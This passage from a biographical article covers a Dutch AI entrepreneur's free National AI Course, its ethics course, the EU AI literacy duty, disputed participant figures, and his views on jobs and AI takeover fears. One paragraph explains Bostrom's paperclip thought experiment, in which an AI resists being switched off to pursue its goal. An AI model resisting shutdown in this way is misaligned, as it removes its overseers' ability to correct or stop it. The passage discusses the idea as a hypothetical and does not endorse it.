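By then he had sold Aigency to Info Support, an IT services company from Veenendaal. The Zonebourse profile dates the acquisition to 2 March 2022, the month the ministry's model officially started. The companies did not disclose the price. According to Computable, Aigency wanted to keep growing as part of an established firm, and the two companies celebrated in an Amsterdam food hall in April with an event called "AI just got bigger".

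The same profile describes Aigency as part of Bink Beheer. *Beheer* means "management" and is common in the names of Dutch holding companies, so Bink Beheer may be the parent of Info Support.

Stolze probably no longer runs Aigency. The profile lists him as chief executive, but such sites are often slow to remove people. The speakers' agency nexxworks describes his work as Aigency's founder in the past tense and says he now teaches AI strategy to senior executives at TIAS Business School and is on the faculty of Singularity University.

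## The National AI Course and his public views on AI

While Aigency was building AI for companies and ministries, Stolze found that many of the people he met there misunderstood the technology. He told Dierickx that films like *Terminator* had made AI seem mysterious, and that many people had no idea what it was even though it would shape their world. In May 2018 he called for a free national course on AI in the business newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*.

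Stolze modelled the Dutch Nationale AI-cursus (National AI Course) on Elements of AI, an online course that the University of Helsinki had developed for all Finns. Registration opened on 21 December 2018 and lessons followed in January, according to Computable. Brouwers reported in *After a Finnish example, a National AI course aims at 1%* that the course's makers hoped to reach 1% of the Dutch population, or about 170,000 people. The 1% target probably came from Finland too. Elements of AI has the same aim for the EU as a whole, according to *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, a policy brief by Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026) for the think tank interface.

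Stolze told Dierickx that the course had "no real business model". It probably helped his business anyway, since managers who know what machine learning is make better customers for an AI company. He described the course to I amsterdam as "another part of our work at Aigency", meant to keep the Netherlands from being left behind.

### Eight parts and a certificate

The course took four to five hours on a computer, tablet or phone, and anyone who completed all eight parts got a certificate, according to Amsterdam Science Park's *National ai course launched* (2019). The first two parts introduced AI, and the third asked whether a search engine counts as AI, which is a good question for beginners because people tend to stop calling a technology AI once they are used to it. The next two parts covered machine learning and deep learning, a kind of machine learning that uses neural networks with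 many layers. The last three were about AI in daily life, the rules that apply to it and the future of work.

In five hours, people can learn what it means for a program to learn from examples, and perhaps how to ask an employer or a city council sensible questions about such a program, but not how to build one. Waag's *De Nationale AI-Cursus*, a more recent course listing, estimates 10 to 15 hours, so the course may have grown, or Waag may expect people to work more slowly.

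AI for Good, the research network ICAI and Elephant Road started the project. Iris Koolen of Elephant Road developed the online course, according to *Free Dutch AI course*. She and her colleagues took the Finnish material and added contributions from 13 experts in the Netherlands and Belgium. Four were from the University of Amsterdam. Max Welling and Rianne van den Berg worked on machine learning, Cees Snoek taught computers to interpret images, and Maarten de Rijke specialised in search engines. Others came from law and ethics, including Mireille Hildebrandt of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft University of Technology.

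The course's backers included Rabobank, the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize, Deloitte, Intel, Samsung and the interior ministry's digital training academy. Several sold AI or wanted to use it on their customers, so they stood to gain if the public felt comfortable with it. But 12 of the 13 experts were academics, which must have made it harder to turn the course into an advertisement.

### Schools and ethics

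In October 2019 Stolze launched a version for secondary schools with Enzo Knol, a YouTuber popular with Dutch teenagers. They taught 100 students at the Netherlands Institute for Sound and Vision in Hilversum, in what the organisers called the "Greatest AI Lesson". The telecoms company KPN helped fund the course. It had five online modules, mainly for 13- to 15-year-olds, with free teaching materials from the organisation FutureNL, according to KPN's *Vlogger Enzo Knol, teacher for a day during “Greatest AI lesson”*. There was also a junior app. Stolze told I amsterdam that the youngest participant in the main course was a ten-year-old called Isabella, who wrote to him about it.

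People who took the main course kept asking how they could be sure that companies and governments were using AI responsibly. Stolze took the question to professors and other experts, and together they made a second free course, AI and Ethics. SIDN's *Creators of the National AI Course launch new course* describes ten sections built around everyday dilemmas. In one, participants consider how they would feel about a robot assessing their CV. Quirine Eijkman of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights then explains the risks of recruitment algorithms, and participants draw their own conclusions. The SIDN Fund, which supports projects for a safer and more open internet, paid for a recording studio and illustrations and introduced Stolze to some of the experts.

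The CV example works because it gives people a personal reason to care about the answer. An applicant may like the idea of a program that ignores her accent, until she learns that it was trained on the company's past hiring decisions and may reproduce the prejudices of the people who made them.

By 2021 the Dutch could take either Stolze's adaptation or the original Elements of AI, which the Netherlands AI Coalition was also offering, according to Tilburg University's *Free course on basic AI knowledge by NL AI Coalition* (2021). Stolze's course continued after Aigency was sold. A foundation called Stichting Lowercase now develops it, with separate versions for particular industries and groups. HKU (2026), an arts university in Utrecht, recommends the basic course, the ethics course and one for the creative industries.

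### Fifty days of AI and a weaker law

On 9 April 2025 Stolze challenged everyone to do something with AI every day until 28 May. The campaign, *50 Dagen AI* ("50 Days of AI"), published a daily video on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, sometimes a lesson for beginners and sometimes a tip for advanced users. Participants could also try a prompt. Knol returned as a guest, along with Tirsa With of the children's science programme *Het Klokhuis*.

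Computable linked the campaign to the EU AI Act. The Act had required employers to make their staff AI-literate since 2 February, although Computable wrote that they would "soon" have to. The duty applies to organisations of any size and in any industry that supply or use AI systems. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. Stolze had argued for organising this nationally since 2018, and employers such as the railway company NS, KLM, ING and Albert Heijn had already used his course for their staff.

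The AI literacy duty is now weaker. The European Commission proposed replacing it with voluntary measures that governments would encourage, but two committees of the European Parliament insisted on keeping it, according to law.co.il's *EU Advances Simplification of the AI Act* (2026). The compromise entered into force on 27 July 2026. Organisations previously had to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. They must now "take measures to support" it, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, calls this a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort. A company whose staff took a course and learned nothing had arguably broken the old rule, but under the new one it can cite the course as a measure it took.

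National authorities were due to start enforcing the Act in August 2026, according to CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, so the duty became weaker just before they could enforce it. People who operate high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring, still face stricter training requirements, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). But the high-risk rules for such systems now apply only from December 2027.

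A general course is probably a good start on meeting the duty, but it is rarely enough by itself. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, advises organisations to consider the risks of the particular systems they use and to record the training they give. A bank employee who relies on a credit-scoring model needs to know when that model goes wrong, which no national course can teach. Velasco and colleagues therefore propose three levels of training: a baseline for everyone, more for people who use AI in their jobs, and the most for people who oversee high-risk systems. They place Elements of AI at the baseline, and the National AI Course belongs there too.

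They also complain that companies mostly train people to be productive with AI, while the law is about whether people understand how AI fails and causes harm. A daily prompt is closer to what the companies want, and the older ethics course fits the law's purpose better.

### How many people, and what did they learn?

The figures for the course's reach come mostly from Stolze, his partners and companies that book him as a speaker. These companies include Denk Producties, an events company that also backed the course, and the speakers' agency nexxworks.

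| Figure | What it counts | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | People in the Netherlands who had "taken" the course | About 2019 | I amsterdam |
| 15,000 | Enrolments in the school course | October 2019 | KPN |
| 30,000 | People who had "done" the course | Undated | SIDN |
| 260,000 | "Participants": 220,000 in the Netherlands and 40,000 in Flanders | December 2021 | Dierickx |
| 300,000 | People "reached" | 2023 or later | Denk Producties |
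| 500,000 | People "reached" in the Benelux | 2026 | nexxworks |

If the 2021 figure is right, the course had passed its target, since 220,000 is about 1.3% of the Dutch population. The Flemish figure is about 0.6% of the population of Flanders. The later totals cover a larger area or do not specify one, so they are of little use for measuring growth in the Netherlands.

It is also unclear what counts as a participant. Only KPN's figure is clearly a count of enrolments. The others could include everyone who opened the first lesson, and most people who start a free online course usually don't finish it. If one in ten finished, half a million participants would mean 50,000 people with a certificate, which would still be impressive for a course that began as a volunteer's idea in a newspaper. Some people may have been counted twice, because Stolze planned to email everyone who had taken the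 main course to tell them about the ethics course.

SIDN's figure may help, but it is not a safe basis for a calculation. The article containing it is undated, and in it Stolze says he set up the course in 2017, a year before his newspaper appeal. If the article appeared shortly before December 2021, 30,000 people could have completed the course while 220,000 had started it. The organisers send out the certificates, so they presumably know how many there are and could settle the question by publishing the number.

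Even completion figures would not show what people learned, and nobody seems to have published an independent evaluation of the course. Velasco and colleagues write that no published evidence shows that any AI literacy programme, public or private, does what the AI Act asks. They cite a review which found that existing AI literacy tests were designed for students and the general public, and that few had been checked thoroughly.

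A useful evaluation would not be very difficult. An employer like KLM could randomly assign half of a group of volunteers to start in January and the other half in March, then give everyone the same test in February. The difference in scores would show what the course had taught. A second test a year later would show how much people remembered.

### "Complete nonsense" about jobs

The main course ends with the future of work. In 2021 Stolze told Dierickx that reports of robots and algorithms replacing jobs were "complete nonsense", and that journalists kept quoting them even though they had been wrong. He said the latest research had concluded that robotisation would create more jobs than it replaced, and that unemployment was lowest in the countries with the most automation. He also argued that a job is never just one task, and that AI takes over "microtasks", such as finding information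 in one place and copying it to another, leaving people more time for work that needs creativity, compassion and empathy.

KPN, Stolze's partner in the school course, took the forecasts more seriously than he did. It had a booth where employees could see what percentage of their work robots might take over. When it announced the school launch, it also cited a prediction that a large majority of the jobs of 2030 did not exist yet. That prediction deserved Stolze's scorn, since most people in 2030 will surely still be doing jobs like nursing, teaching and driving.

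His comparison between countries, like the happiness survey he relied on in 2009, does not show which factor causes the other. Employers who cannot find workers have more reason to buy robots, so low unemployment may lead to automation rather than result from it.

The argument about tasks is better, and economists still make it. In Vox's *Jobs at risk*, Anna Salomons, a professor who studies automation and work, gives the example of radiologists, who do much more than analyse images. But if AI takes over some of the tasks, an employer may need fewer people for the rest. Suppose nine junior lawyers spend a third of their time searching legal texts, and software takes over the searching. Six of them could do the remaining work. The firm will keep all nine only if it finds more for them to do, perhaps because cheaper advice attracts more clients.

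Something like this seems to be happening to young people in the Netherlands. According to the broadcaster EO, the public employment agency UWV reported a decline in starter jobs, partly because of AI. Frank Verduijn, a labour market adviser at UWV, said this affected young IT workers and junior law firm staff who prepare cases by searching legislation. He added that few whole jobs were disappearing and that AI was mostly taking over individual tasks. Stolze had described the mechanism correctly, but he had expected it to free up workers' time, and it has left some beginners without a starter job.

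Creative work is not reliably safe from AI either. In IO+'s *AI smoothens the rhythms of humanity but it's riskier than fire*, Van de Weijer notes that demand on freelance writing platforms collapsed after the release of ChatGPT. He thinks AI is much less of a threat to people who challenge others to think differently, which may include good interviewers, but that it is good at turning other people's ideas into text. Many people earned their living from this kind of work.

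The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* surveyed more than 1,000 employers, who also expect AI and robots to greatly reduce the share of work that people do (University of Amsterdam, 2025). Employers' expectations have been wrong before. The press can also get the numbers badly wrong. Vox attributes to the same report a figure of up to nine million Dutch jobs at risk, which would be nearly every job in the country.

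Stolze was right to distrust the most dramatic forecasts, and Verduijn's account supports his view where whole jobs are concerned. But "complete nonsense" was far too strong, because even if AI creates more jobs than it destroys, a 50-year-old translator may not be able to take one of the new ones.

His later publicity makes the claim harder to defend. The Digital Summit website's description of his talk "Tech From the Future" promises that with generative AI "your employees will be 4x more productive", but gives no evidence for the figure. If it were true, a company could do its current work with a quarter of its staff, and would have to sell four times as much to keep everyone busy. Some companies could do that, but most sell things their customers need only in limited numbers, such as insurance policies or tax returns.

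### Electricity and Terminators

Stolze likes to call AI "the new electricity", a phrase he takes from the AI researcher Andrew Ng. At the launch of the course he gave his own version, saying that everything with a plug could eventually become a self-learning system. The comparison conveys how widely AI will spread, and that people will often use it without noticing. It conveys the danger less well because electricity, though it can kill people, does not make plans as AI systems increasingly do. Van de Weijer compares AI with fire, considers AI the riskier of the two, and says people must set limits on what machines may do.

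Stolze told I amsterdam around 2019 that all the stories about Terminators and machines taking over the world were "rubbish" and "science fiction". There is a reasonable case for this view, since films about machines that become conscious and hate people are a poor guide to software that sorts invoices. Someone who worries about killer robots may overlook a recruitment program that rejects her because of where she lives. Stolze had also met officials and managers whose ideas about AI came from films, and he had to correct those ideas before he could teach them anything.

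The serious argument about extreme risk is that a very capable AI with a badly chosen goal could be dangerous even if it hates no one. In a thought experiment, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined such an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would resist being switched off, because it could then make no more paperclips, and it would use up resources that people need. People can reasonably disagree about whether anyone will build such a system and whether engineers will find ways to control it, but pointing out that *Terminator* is a film does not settle either question.

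Stolze also reportedly translated the Asilomar AI Principles into Dutch, though this is hard to confirm. Researchers and others drew up these 23 principles around a conference in California in 2017. A resolution on LegiScan, a database of American legislation, reproduces them, beginning with the goal of creating "beneficial intelligence". A later principle is that efforts to prevent catastrophic or existential risks should be in proportion to their expected impact. Someone who thinks such a disaster unlikely can still accept this, since a small chance of an enormous loss can justify a lot of prevention. Someone who considers the whole subject rubbish would find it much harder to accept, though Stolze could have translated the principles without agreeing with all of them.

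Van den Hoven, one of the experts in Stolze's course, took a more cautious view of powerful AI. According to Computable, he signed the 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work on their most powerful systems. The letter also warned of propaganda and untruth, so his signature does not prove that he feared an AI takeover. *AI has the potential to save humanity*, a Cursor article about two Eindhoven researchers who supported the pause, is more direct about the danger, and its full title adds that AI could also wipe humanity out.

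Stolze was right about the films, but he shouldn't have dismissed everything that resembles them. A course meant to help people enter the debate well informed should explain why some experts are afraid, even to students who will end up disagreeing with those experts.

Stolze does not seem to have withdrawn his remarks about jobs or Terminators since 2023. In 2025 he campaigned to get more people to use and understand AI, and the publicity for his talk includes the line "suddenly anything is possible". He now focuses more on generative AI, but he is still optimistic despite his disappointment with social media.

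Some of that optimism comes from his work outside business. He told Dierickx that he organised hackathons to bring charities together with programmers and went every year to the AI for Good conference in Geneva. His favourite example was a project with the Red Cross. After a natural disaster, ordinary online maps may show roads that are gone, so volunteers drew roads, rivers and buildings on satellite pictures. A deep learning program learned from their drawings and could then make new maps for rescue workers without the volunteers. The mapping is a good example of what he means by a microtask, and since volunteers had done it, nobody lost a salary when it was automated.

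### Teaching executives

The two teaching posts that nexxworks lists for Stolze, at TIAS and Singularity University, are hard to confirm. TIAS offers a suitable three-day course in Dutch, the *AI and Strategy for Executives Master Class*, but promotes it with another lecturer, Jeroen De Flander. Stolze may give a guest lecture on that course or teach in a different programme.

The evidence that Stolze joined the faculty of Singularity University is also second-hand. It comes from the agency's profile and a faculty biography that Coursalytics reproduces. The biography describes Aigency as a platform at Amsterdam Science Park, so it probably dates from before he sold the company. He very probably did join the faculty, but the biography is too old to show that he still teaches there. The Digital Summit lists him as a member of Aigency's advisory board, which suggests he kept a link with the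 company after he stopped running it.
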